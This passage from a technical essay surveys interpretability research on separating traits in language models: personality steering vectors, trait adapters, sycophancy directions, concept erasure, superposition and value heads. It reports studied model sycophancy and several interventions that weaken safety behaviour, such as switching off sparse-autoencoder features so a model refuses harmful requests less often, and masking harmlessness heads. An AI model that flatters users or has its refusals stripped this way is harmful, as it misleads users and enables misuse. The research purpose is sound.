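They also added the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the strength of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, but extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1. On average, one unit of the compassionate vector changed agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6, and the pattern was similar at four neighbouring layers.

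Some of the ten vectors overlap considerably, although Feng and colleagues call them "approximately orthogonal". The overlap between "calm" and "dependable" is 0.75, and the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" is 0.60. They claim that these overlaps do little harm because the side effects are predictable. When they added twice the "nervous" vector, the score for "nervous" rose by 83.8 points and the score for "careless" rose by 15.4. The side effect was in the direction the overlap would suggest and about a fifth the size of the main effect.

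They then tested whether side effects add up, by combining the inventive and nervous vectors. Their figures allow the four-cell comparison directly, with traits added instead of removed:

| Vectors added | "Inventive" score | "Nervous" score | "Careless" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
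| Interaction | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The side effect on "careless" is exactly the sum of the two separate side effects, and the interactions in the other two columns are tiny. But this is only one pair of traits, and the researchers chose it because the two vectors barely overlap. If every pair behaved this way, a developer could measure each vector once and calculate the effect of any combination.

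Another pair in the same paper looks less additive. Without any other vector, subtracting the compassionate vector lowered the compassion score by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector added, the same subtraction lowered agreeableness by less than 6 points, from 91.0 to 85.3. The paper describes both as scores from the same procedure, and the starting values nearly match. If the scores are comparable, the interaction is 85.3 − 71.8 − 91.0 + 90.8 = 13.3 points. A ceiling can't explain this, because both scores started at about 91. Perhaps the judge scores outgoing answers as warm even when the model is less compassionate. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, which may also come from differences in how the two experiments sampled or scored answers. Still, this pair includes a subtraction, while the more additive result above involves only additions.

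The vectors also affected how often the model gave unsafe answers, which none of them targeted. Without steering, 25.3% of a set of harmful prompts got an unsafe answer. Adding the "inventive" vector raised this to 29.8%, while adding its opposite, "consistent", lowered it to 20.5%, and adding "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%. The changes are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, but a developer adjusting how inventive a model is would want its tendency to refuse harmful requests to stay fixed.

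### Adapters for the same five dimensions

Researchers have tried the same thing with weights. A low-rank adapter is a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. One team trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the Big Five dimensions. The training material described a character that is high or low on one dimension and does not vary on the other four. A teacher model wrote preferred and rejected answers based on that description, and the team then trained Llama on text in which it wrote about its own character.

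Every adapter changed its own trait more than other traits, though each had some effect on the others. The models mostly kept their general abilities. Multiplying an adapter's weights by a constant scaled the trait, and multiplying by −1 reversed it, so an inverted amplifier acted much like a suppressor. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model that tends to express frustration when given impossible puzzles, inverting the neuroticism amplifier also reduced the frustration about as much as the trained suppressor did.

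The experiment closest to a separability test combined the conscientiousness suppressor with the extraversion amplifier. Together, they left conscientiousness about as low as the suppressor alone did, and extraversion about as high as the amplifier alone did. Scores for the other three traits also stayed fairly close to those that the single adapters produced. But the team found these scores harder to predict, which matters because neither adapter targeted those traits. In a second test, the team varied the strengths of the openness and neuroticism amplifiers, and the two traits again moved fairly independently. Performance got worse once the adapters' combined strength went much above 2, though less so in larger models.

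Lowering agreeableness had a less predictable effect on safety. The model complied with more harmful requests, even though the training material's definition of agreeableness included trust and compliance. The definition also included altruism and concern for others, which may be what had restrained the model. A developer who suppressed agreeableness to make the assistant less compliant would have made it more compliant with harmful requests.

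Raising agreeableness reduced harmful compliance but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness alone had a negligible effect on those refusals. A rescaled combination of the two reduced harmful compliance while causing few extra refusals of harmless requests. This is useful in practice, but it isn't clear that addition explains it. If conscientiousness barely affects refusals of harmless requests, adding it should not cancel the ones that agreeableness causes. The difference may come from the rescaling.

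The team also trained a control adapter on instructions not to vary on any of the five traits, but it still changed the model. In a test of how often the model apologises for a correct answer after the user wrongly objects, the control had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness amplifier. Part of a trait's apparent effect may therefore come from the training procedure.

All ten trait adapters did share a component that set them apart from the original model. This by-product of training was easy to find, but when the team shifted the adapters along it, hoping to make them cleaner, the adapters stopped expressing their traits.

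### One name, several dispositions

Another kind of evidence comes from dispositions that look like one thing but can be controlled separately. A developer who wants a model to stop pleasing users might worry that it will also stop agreeing with them when they are right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two behaviors can be separated in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*.

The researchers distinguished three behaviours. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, even though it would answer 6 without the user's suggestion, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user claims 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. Calling the user's question brilliant is sycophantic praise, whatever answer the model gives. They built thousands of such examples from arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model reliably answers correctly when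 nobody suggests an answer.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with an overlap of about 0.99. The overlap fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. This separation is surprising, since both kinds of agreement consist of repeating what the user said. The model apparently represents whether the user's claim is true, and not only that it is agreeing. The direction for praise overlapped with neither kind of agreement by more than 0.2 at any depth.

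Steering confirmed the separation. Averaged over all layers, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the more affected of the other two by 1.0. The results were less clean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The results also varied by layer. Depending on the model and behaviour, steering changed the target behaviour by at least three points, and by at least three times the side effect, at between 11% and 63% of layers.

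On harder questions, which invite common misconceptions, Vennemeyer and colleagues report selectivity ratios of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement, 2.9 for genuine agreement and 14.3 for praise. The ratio is the change in the target behaviour divided by the largest change in another behaviour, with any side effect smaller than one point counted as one point. The absolute changes are small. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to 45.3% and genuine agreement from 6.2% to 6.0%. The ratio of 4.5 is therefore the 4.5-point drop divided by the one-point minimum.

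Genuine agreement was also rare on these questions, so it had little room to fall. The contrast is less impressive in proportion to starting levels, with sycophantic agreement falling by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%. The model still agreed with misinformation 45% of the time, so it had not lost its sycophancy. On the controlled arithmetic and factual questions, the researchers could not test suppression of sycophantic agreement because the model almost never showed it without steering.

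In another experiment, the researchers came closer to removal by projecting out all the directions they had found for one behaviour. A simple linear score could then no longer detect that behaviour in the activations, but in the later layers it could still detect the other two. In the early layers, removing genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, as expected from their overlap there. These results concern what can be read from the activations, not what the model does. However, the researchers could still steer the third behaviour selectively after projecting out the directions for the other two.

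The separation also appeared in longer conversations, though it was weaker on one measure. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, thirteen times the effect of adding the direction for genuine agreement. It also made the model reverse its position more often, but that increase was only 1.4 times the increase from the genuine-agreement direction. Not every study of sycophancy finds that its parts are independent.

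### Two kinds of refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026) split refusal in a similar way in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. Gemma-2-9B-IT, another small open model, refuses both requests for dangerous instructions and questions about itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The overlap between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.25.

Khindkar and Povarova suppressed each kind of refusal separately with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once. When they switched off the 250 features at layer 20 most closely tied to refusing harmful requests, the refusal rate on those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused 100% of questions about itself. Switching off the 250 features tied to refusing questions about the model lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 100% to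 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Switching off random features changed neither refusal rate.

This is stronger evidence than most of the additions above, because the intervention removes one disposition and the neighbouring one survives. But the sample is small, with at most 20 test prompts in each category. If an edit made the model stop refusing one in ten requests of a kind the edit wasn't meant to affect, a test with 20 prompts would still show no change about 12% of the time.

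The size of the second effect also depended on the measure. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, suppressing refusals of questions about the model raised the score by 0.20, which is not distinguishable from zero. Most of the lost refusals had become polite evasions. Selectivity also depended on the layer. At layer 31, suppressing refusals of harmful requests raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65, nearly as much as the intended increase of 0.75 for harmful requests.

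### Combining many vectors

Experiments that test only one or two chosen pairs of traits may have chosen pairs that happen to work. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) avoided this in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* by testing all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. They first measured each trait alone. Three traits were "natural", meaning the model already expressed them strongly and steering added little. The other 16 were "steerable", meaning the model expressed them less by default and steering brought them out.

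They then added both vectors of each pair at the highest strength they used. They call the result destructive if both traits lose more than 20 points compared with steering each alone. Some pairs of steerable traits were destructive, but no pair that included a natural trait was. Three of the traits are natural, so 51 of the 171 pairs included at least one.

This is encouraging for someone who wants to edit a model without disturbing its defaults, which seem robust to a strong push towards something else. But a natural trait could still weaken considerably without the pair counting as a collapse. If one trait in a pair holds up and the other loses 30 points, Zeng and colleagues class the pair as "dominant". They also only added vectors and never subtracted them, so they didn't test how the other traits respond when a default is removed.

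Combining more than two vectors works even less well. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, and combined up to four of them in two small open models. Their methods included adding each vector at a different layer and making the vectors perpendicular before summing them. With every method, the traits became much weaker as the number of vectors grew, and stronger steering made the text less coherent.

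Some of that weakening may have little to do with interference. Two of the methods average the vectors, so each of four vectors contributes only a quarter of what it would alone, unless the researchers increase the overall strength. But the weakening also occurred with the methods that add vectors at full strength, where averaging can't explain it. Subbiah and colleagues had also picked sets of preferences that go well together, so the traits did not conflict.

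The researchers also found that a single vector could be unreliable. Many vectors worked well on the short questions used to extract them but much less well in summaries or emails. A vector that fails to bring out a trait in an email may also fail to remove it there, so a developer would need to test removal on the tasks the model will perform.

### From addition to removal

Together, these experiments make it quite plausible that many traits have their own directions, and that the effects of moderate changes along two of them often add. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a trait is removed entirely.

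Adding and subtracting the same vector can have very different effects. Feng and colleagues found that adding the calm vector raised the score for "calm" by 0.5 points, while subtracting it lowered the score by 41.3. For "dependable" the figures were 0.2 and 24.6. Dispositions that a model already has in full are also the ones a developer might want to remove, so the additions provide the least evidence about the cases that matter. The subtractions still left most of these traits in place. The model scored 68.9 for "dependable" and 71.8 for "compassionate" after the corresponding vector was subtracted.

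Moderate changes like these, or like removing a tenth of caution in the earlier example, could also miss a dependence between two values that becomes large only when one is nearly gone.

None of these studies tested the balance among the traits that remained. They scored each trait separately, mostly on prompts where no other trait conflicted with it. The nearest exception is a scenario from Feng and colleagues in which a public defender has to turn down lunch with colleagues because of a court deadline, so agreeableness and conscientiousness favour different answers. The unsteered model declined apologetically. After the researchers added the dependable vector and subtracted the outgoing and compassionate ones, it declined firmly. But they had steered both of the conflicting traits, so this shift was the intended effect. To test separability, they would have had to subtract only the outgoing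 vector and check over many such scenarios whether the model still resolved the conflict between agreeableness and conscientiousness in the same way.

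## Overlapping trait directions

Projecting out a trait direction also removes part of any other trait whose direction overlaps with it, and a larger overlap means more is removed. The balance between two remaining traits can therefore shift even if the developer meant to leave both alone.

### Three directions and one projection

Take three directions of length one: k for the trait to remove, and i and j for two traits to keep. The overlap is 0.6 between k and i, 0.1 between k and j, and 0 between i and j. Suppose all three traits are active at strength 1, so the activations are

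h = k + i + j

A trait's reading is the component of h along that trait's direction. The reading of i is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, because k overlaps with i by 0.6. The reading of j is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the reading of k is 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7.

Projecting out k subtracts 1.7k from h. This lowers the reading of i by 1.7 × 0.6 = 1.02, to 0.58, and the reading of j by 1.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, to 0.93. Trait i had the higher reading before, and now j does.

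Of the 1.02 drop in the reading of i, 0.6 was k's own contribution, which the developer wanted to remove. Another 0.36 was i's own contribution, because 0.6 of i lies along k and 0.6 of that counts toward the reading of i. The remaining 0.06 came from the part of j that lies along k. In general, projecting out a direction that has overlap o with a trait removes o² of the trait's own contribution to its reading. An overlap of 0.1 removes 1%, and an overlap of 0.75, which Feng and colleagues found between "calm" and "dependable", would remove 56%.

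The side effect is easiest to see on a request where k is not active. Then h = i + j, and the readings of i and j are both 1. The reading of k is still 0.7, because i and j each have a component along k. The projection subtracts 0.7k, which again leaves readings of 0.58 for i and 0.93 for j. Suppose i favours complying, j favours refusing, and the log-odds of complying are the reading of i minus the reading of j. The probability of complying then falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The removed trait was irrelevant to this request, as caution was to the exaggerated cover letter, so the change counts against separability.

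### Subtracting only one trait's contribution

Subtracting exactly k from the original activations leaves i + j:

| Activations | Reading of i | Reading of j |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| After projecting out k | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| After subtracting exactly k | 1 | 1 |

To do this, the developer has to know how strongly k is active, and the reading of 1.7 overstates it. The correct amount comes from a different vector, k\*, whose dot product is 1 with k and 0 with both i and j. This is the dual vector of k. Here it is

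k\* = (k − 0.6i − 0.1j) / 0.63

and its dot product with h is (1.7 − 0.96 − 0.11) / 0.63 = 1. Replacing h with h − k(k\*·h) is an oblique projection. It subtracts along k, like the ordinary (orthogonal) projection, but uses k\* to decide how much to subtract.

k\* depends on both i and j. A developer who knew about i but not j would use (k − 0.6i) / 0.64, which gives 1.16 instead of 1, and the readings would end up at 0.91 and 0.98. That error is small because j barely overlaps with k. But a language model has a great many directions, and each relevant one the developer doesn't know about can add to the error.

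In the example so far, the later layers read i along i. They might instead have learned to read it with its dual vector, i\*, which is orthogonal to j and k. The reading of i is then 1 both before and after the projection, and the same goes for j. But the projection subtracts 1.7 of k where only 1 was present, which leaves k at −0.7. The same overlap of 0.6 can therefore cause a large side effect or none, depending on how the rest of the network reads the activations.

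The personality vectors give a rough hint about which case is more realistic. "Nervous" and "careless" overlap by 0.60, but adding the nervous vector changed the carelessness score only about a fifth as much as the nervousness score. If the later layers read each trait along its own vector, the ratio might be closer to three fifths. This is weak evidence, because a judge's scores need not be proportional to activations, but it suggests that the damage can be smaller than the overlap implies.

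### What erasure methods guarantee

Fairness researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to remove gender from a model's activations without losing other information. They usually aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the removed concept from the activations better than a constant guess.

Iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps because information about the concept is often spread across several directions. But each round also removes whatever else lies along the new direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of this method with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average activations.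 The single projection removed the concept about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, with fewer changes in which words were nearest to one another.

This difference between averages is also the standard recipe for a trait direction. Plain projection therefore already hides a trait from linear classifiers, at least on the data that produced the direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves why: activations are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average. Many projections achieve this, and the paper derives the one that changes the activations least, called least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. For a trait that is either present or absent, with v as the difference between the averages, its formula reduces to

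r(h) = h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

Here μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. LEACE is an oblique projection because it subtracts along v but uses Σ⁻¹v to compute how much to subtract. If the strengths of k, i and j vary independently across the data, Σ⁻¹v points along the dual vector k\*, and LEACE makes the exact correction without anyone having to list i and j. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary erasure of a steering direction is the same as LEACE when the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions.

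The choice of projection can greatly affect how much damage erasure does. Using LEACE to erase information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an older open model, raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An earlier method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, although both methods give the same guarantee about parts of speech. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The older method presumably did more damage because it removed other information too. Parts of speech are far more basic to language than honesty or caution, so removing a trait need not do this much harm.

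LEACE can leave a trait partly active because it subtracts only the trait's deviation from its average. If caution is active at strength 1 in half the data and 0 in the other half, LEACE leaves it at 0.5 everywhere. No linear classifier can then tell the two halves apart, but the model may now be moderately cautious in tasks where it showed no caution before, such as writing cover letters. Removing the remaining caution would also require subtracting a constant.

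The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, but a language model's later layers are nonlinear. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes guardedness over the whole dataset from guardedness within each group of a task, and the first does not guarantee the second. Suppose caution raises some activation in medical requests and lowers it by the same amount in business requests. The two effects cancel in the overall average, so the activations may count as guarded, yet a classifier that looks only at medical requests can still detect caution. A similar effect may explain a result from the LEACE paper on short biographies. After the team erased gender, a profession classifier still recognised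 men and women in the same profession at different rates, though the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

For separability, LEACE's main weakness is that it protects no other trait in particular. It keeps the average change small, but a small change can still affect something important. If cautious answers in the data are also more honest, the difference between the average activations for cautious and other answers contains some honesty, and LEACE erases that too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a constraint that the activations must keep exactly the same covariance with a second variable chosen by the researcher. Its example is a system that screens CVs, where removing gender can also remove information about professions.

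A developer could use this method to protect honesty while erasing caution. But it requires labelled data for every value the developer wants to protect, and it cannot work if honesty and caution share the same direction. It also preserves only the information about honesty that a linear classifier can detect, not how much the model acts on that information.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice among these projections does not affect predictions if one retrains an unregularised linear classifier afterwards, because the classifier can adapt. The choice does matter when the later layers of an edited language model are left unchanged, as they usually are, so a good result from a retrained classifier is weak evidence of how the edited model will behave.

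### A space of 240 traits

The largest set of measurements of how much real trait directions overlap is in *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), who studied three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They listed 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", with the help of another language model. They built a vector for each trait at the middle layer, much as Feng and colleagues did, from the model's answers under five pairs of opposing instructions. They kept a trait only if a judge model's scores for the two answers differed by at least 50 points out of 100 in at least ten pairs.

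They then applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions, called components, that account for as much of the variation among the vectors as possible. Just four components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven did so in Llama 3.3 70B. These are some of the traits at the two ends of the first three:

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
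|---|---|---|---|
| First | calm, methodical / edgy, mercurial | calm, serious / mercurial, edgy | diplomatic, supportive / flippant, bitter |
| Second | literal, concise / charismatic, curious | literal, grounded / rhetorical, artistic | reserved, detached / dramatic, poetic |
| Third | accommodating, casual / dominant, arrogant | benevolent, forgiving / esoteric, callous | casual, accessible / technical, erudite |

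The first component runs from traits expected of an AI assistant to traits that developers discourage.

These figures put a lower limit on the typical overlap. If all the vectors have the same length, measured from their common average, the average squared overlap is smallest when the 70% is spread evenly over the four components. It is then 0.7²/4, or about 0.12, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.35, positive or negative. With seven components the limit is 0.26. Random directions in a space of this size typically overlap by only about 0.01.

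A trait that overlaps with the removed one by 0.35 loses about 12% of its own contribution, which may be tolerable. But the overlaps are very unequal. Two traits that each overlap with the first component by 0.8, and have nothing else in common, overlap with each other by 0.64. Projecting out one would remove 41% of the other's contribution, while a trait with no part in the first component would lose nothing. Removing "calm" could therefore weaken "conscientious" a lot and "curious" very little.

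Traits at opposite ends raise another problem. "Flippant" was among the traits least similar to the default assistant in both Qwen and Llama. If the assistant's activations have a negative component along "flippant", projection raises that component to zero, which may make the model more flippant. Subtractive steering would push the model away from flippancy and also towards calm.

Removing a single trait may still be possible in a low-dimensional trait space. The other 30% of the variance is spread over more than 230 components, and much of what distinguishes one trait from another could lie there. An edit restricted to a trait's distinctive part would spare the traits it overlaps with, but it might not remove the trait itself. This is a concern because the personality adapters described earlier stopped expressing their traits when researchers shifted them along the component they shared.

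The number of components also depends on the list of traits. "Flippant", "irreverent" and "goofy" are near-synonyms, and a list with many such groups will produce few components in any model. The analysis describes how the vectors vary and doesn't test what happens to the other 239 traits when one is removed.

### Where overlap comes from

Two trait directions can overlap because the traits occur together in the training text. Calm characters in writing are often methodical too, and learning this helps a model predict text. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model each text as generated by hidden yes-or-no concepts, and argue that training by gradient descent can give independent concepts almost perpendicular directions. If this carries over to real models, a large overlap is a sign that the traits were not independent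 in the training text.

Lu and colleagues found some evidence that the overlaps date from before assistant training. They repeated their analysis of roles, such as "analyst" and "bard", on the base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text. The first three components matched those of the assistant version, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Because the base model was given answers that the assistant version had written, the match shows that both versions represent the same text similarly, but it is weaker evidence about how the base model would behave.

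Researchers could test this explanation by labeling a sample of training text for many traits and checking whether traits that occur together more often also have directions that overlap more. A better test would be to train several small models on texts that differ only in how often two traits occur together.

The overlap may instead come from the extraction prompts, if telling the model to be calm also makes its answers sound dependable. The judge in Lu and colleagues' study scored each answer only for the target trait, so this effect would have gone unnoticed. A fairly easy check is to score every answer for both traits, then recompute the calm vector from calm and agitated answers that are equally dependable. If the overlap mostly disappears, the prompts caused it.

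The third possibility is a shared cause, where some part of the network helps produce both traits. Testing this requires an intervention. After correcting for the prompts, one would remove calmness with an oblique projection that leaves the reading of dependability fixed, then test dependability on tasks where calmness is irrelevant. If dependability survives, the traits were associated but separable. If every edit that removes calmness also weakens dependability, a shared cause becomes likely.

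Steering along the "Assistant Axis" changed several traits at once, but that doesn't establish such a cause. Moving models away from the assistant end made them more willing to adopt other identities, and stronger steering often made their style mystical or theatrical. Lu and colleagues computed the axis by subtracting the average of all the role vectors from the default assistant's activations, and a direction computed this way would mix many traits even if each had a separate cause.

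These explanations can be true together, since training on text where two traits often occur together can lead the network to build one mechanism for both. Better prompts fix a contaminated vector, and an oblique projection can handle traits that are merely associated. But if the traits share a cause, no choice of direction will remove one and leave the other intact.

### Whether the angle means anything

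All of these overlaps use the ordinary (Euclidean) dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training does not single out this way of measuring angles. A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the dot products λᵀγ between its final activations λ and the output vector γ for each possible next token. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all of these products unchanged.

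The angles between the concept directions do change. Suppose two concepts correspond to the differences (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) between output vectors, which have an overlap of 0.6. Some matrix A sends them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have an overlap of 0. Both versions of the model give every token the same probability, so we cannot infer how the model behaves from the overlap of 0.6 alone.

Park and colleagues instead propose a "causal inner product". They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which all such pairs are perpendicular, and they estimate it from the output vectors of the model's vocabulary. They also prove that the right vector for changing a concept has a dot product of zero with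 the vector that reads any separable concept, so adding it changes the target concept without changing the separable ones. This is the condition that defined k\*, applied to the vector one adds instead of the vector one reads with.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that a vector for steering and a vector for reading are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Comparing them by cosine requires a choice of inner product, which studies often leave unstated. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained model are facts about that model, but say that anyone who draws a broader conclusion must first show that the angles are stable across training runs. Jiang and colleagues' theory offers some support for the ordinary angles, since it explains why training might make them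 meaningful.

The causal inner product cannot show whether two values are separable, because it is defined by assuming which values are separable. If we assume that honesty and caution can vary independently, their directions must be perpendicular by definition. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the related objection that the perpendicular directions reported in this line of research appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. The theory is also built on pairs of single words, such as "king" and "queen", whereas a trait like honesty shows in whole answers and has no obvious equivalent pair.

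Projection uses the ordinary dot product, so the ordinary overlap still determines how much it subtracts. But researchers can separately and directly measure how the later layers respond, by moving the activations a small distance along k and recording how the log-odds change on a request where i and j conflict. If the log-odds stay the same on many such requests, a large overlap between k and i does little harm, at least for small edits.

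## Superposition and components shared by several values

Trait directions may overlap because the traits are related or because the network has too few dimensions to keep all its directions perpendicular. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has space for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents far more properties of a text than that. These properties, called features, range from a mention of one famous person to something as broad as caution. Superposition is the storage of more features than the network has dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. If that overlap is large, removing one value could damage unrelated ones.

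### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. Each feature in the list x is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to h = Wx, which has fewer numbers, and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

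The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains one constant per feature. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active all the time, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

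Two competing terms in the training error explain this. Without the ReLU, the error behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows as their directions overlap. In this linear case it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU makes it worthwhile because it discards negative interference at no cost.

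In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If a single feature is active at strength 1, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, and adding a constant of −0.31 brings the two positive ones to zero. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together at that strength, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81, and both readings become zero. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. At most one of the five is active in 92% of cases when each is zero 90% of the time, but in only 19% when each is zero half the time.

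Removing a direction does a lot of damage in a network packed this tightly. Projecting out one direction of the pentagon removes about 65% (0.81²) of the contribution of each of the two features furthest from it. If two features point in opposite directions, projecting out one also deletes the other. However, Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of their toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

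### Accidental overlap and shared meaning

A language model's activation space has far more dimensions than a plane, so its features can overlap less. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64 or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Suppose 50 other features are active at strength 1. They raise the reading of a given feature about as often as they lower it, so their effects partly cancel, and the total interference is typically √50/64, or about 0.11, which is modest noise on a reading of 1.

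Removing a feature does even less harm to unrelated ones. Projecting out a random direction removes about 0.02% of another feature's own contribution (0.016²), and projecting out a hundred removes about 2.4%. Projecting out either "calm" or "dependable" would remove 56% of the other's contribution.

A steering experiment also suggests that random directions matter little. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with a vector for formality, politeness or sentiment to steering with the same vector plus a random perpendicular direction. The average difference over ten random directions per trait was about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, below the paper's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. The experiment compared only the trait being steered, so it can't rule out changes in others.

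Real features do not have random directions, and the toy models show substantial interference under heavy compression, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out. But the features that matter most for separability are probably not the worst affected. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm. Helpfulness bears on almost every request, so it should be among the features less affected by interference.

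In the toy models, however, training usually made features that occur together perpendicular if there was room, and otherwise placed them side by side. With even less room, the network merged two features a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and stopped representing the difference between them. If a language model had merged caution and honesty this way at some layer, no projection at that layer could remove one and keep the other.

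In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the synthetic features with real text. They trained a similar network to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia. Words with related meanings had overlapping directions, especially under strong compression or with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December".

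The overlap is useful in this network because "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. Each is evidence for the other, so "December" can supply part of the reading for "Christmas". Suppose honesty's own direction similarly supplied 0.6 of its reading and caution supplied the other 0.4 whenever both were active. Even an oblique projection that subtracted exactly caution's contribution would then lower honesty's reading from 1 to 0.6. The drop would occur only on requests where caution had been active, so a test with the exaggerated cover letter would not detect it.

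Feng and colleagues similarly attribute the overlap between their "nervous" and "careless" vectors to texts that describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. There is also some evidence that models use such overlaps. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all five of its personality directions perpendicular to one another weakened steering substantially, which would be surprising if the overlaps were only a by-product of fitting many features into the same space. The paper therefore separates only the pairs with an overlap above 0.5, and concludes that some traits rely on shared structure that the model needs for coherent text.

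Shared meaning therefore seems to make values harder to separate than superposition does. Superposition should also decrease as models gain dimensions, but *Value Entanglement* found that the entanglement it measured did not vary with model size.

### Masking the heads for one value

A component can also serve several values even if their directions within it differ, so removing the whole component affects all of them. Xueqi Ma and colleagues tested this most directly in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, which also contains the theorem about small interventions discussed earlier. They searched six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters for attention heads tied to six qualities of an answer: harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

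For each quality, they used question-answer pairs that people had labelled as good or bad examples. They recorded every attention head's output at the last token and trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell good examples from bad. They called the heads whose classifiers were most accurate on new examples the "value heads" for that quality. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads reached 80% accuracy for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence. But the main experiments masked the top 15%, so most of the masked heads in that model were below 80% accuracy.

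Masking multiplied a head's output by a small factor such as 0.001, which all but switches the head off. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, then judged whether each answer showed the quality. These are the shares of positive judgments for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with harmlessness measured on a set of harmful requests called JailbreakBench:

| Quality | No masking | Random 15% of heads masked | Value heads masked |
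|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
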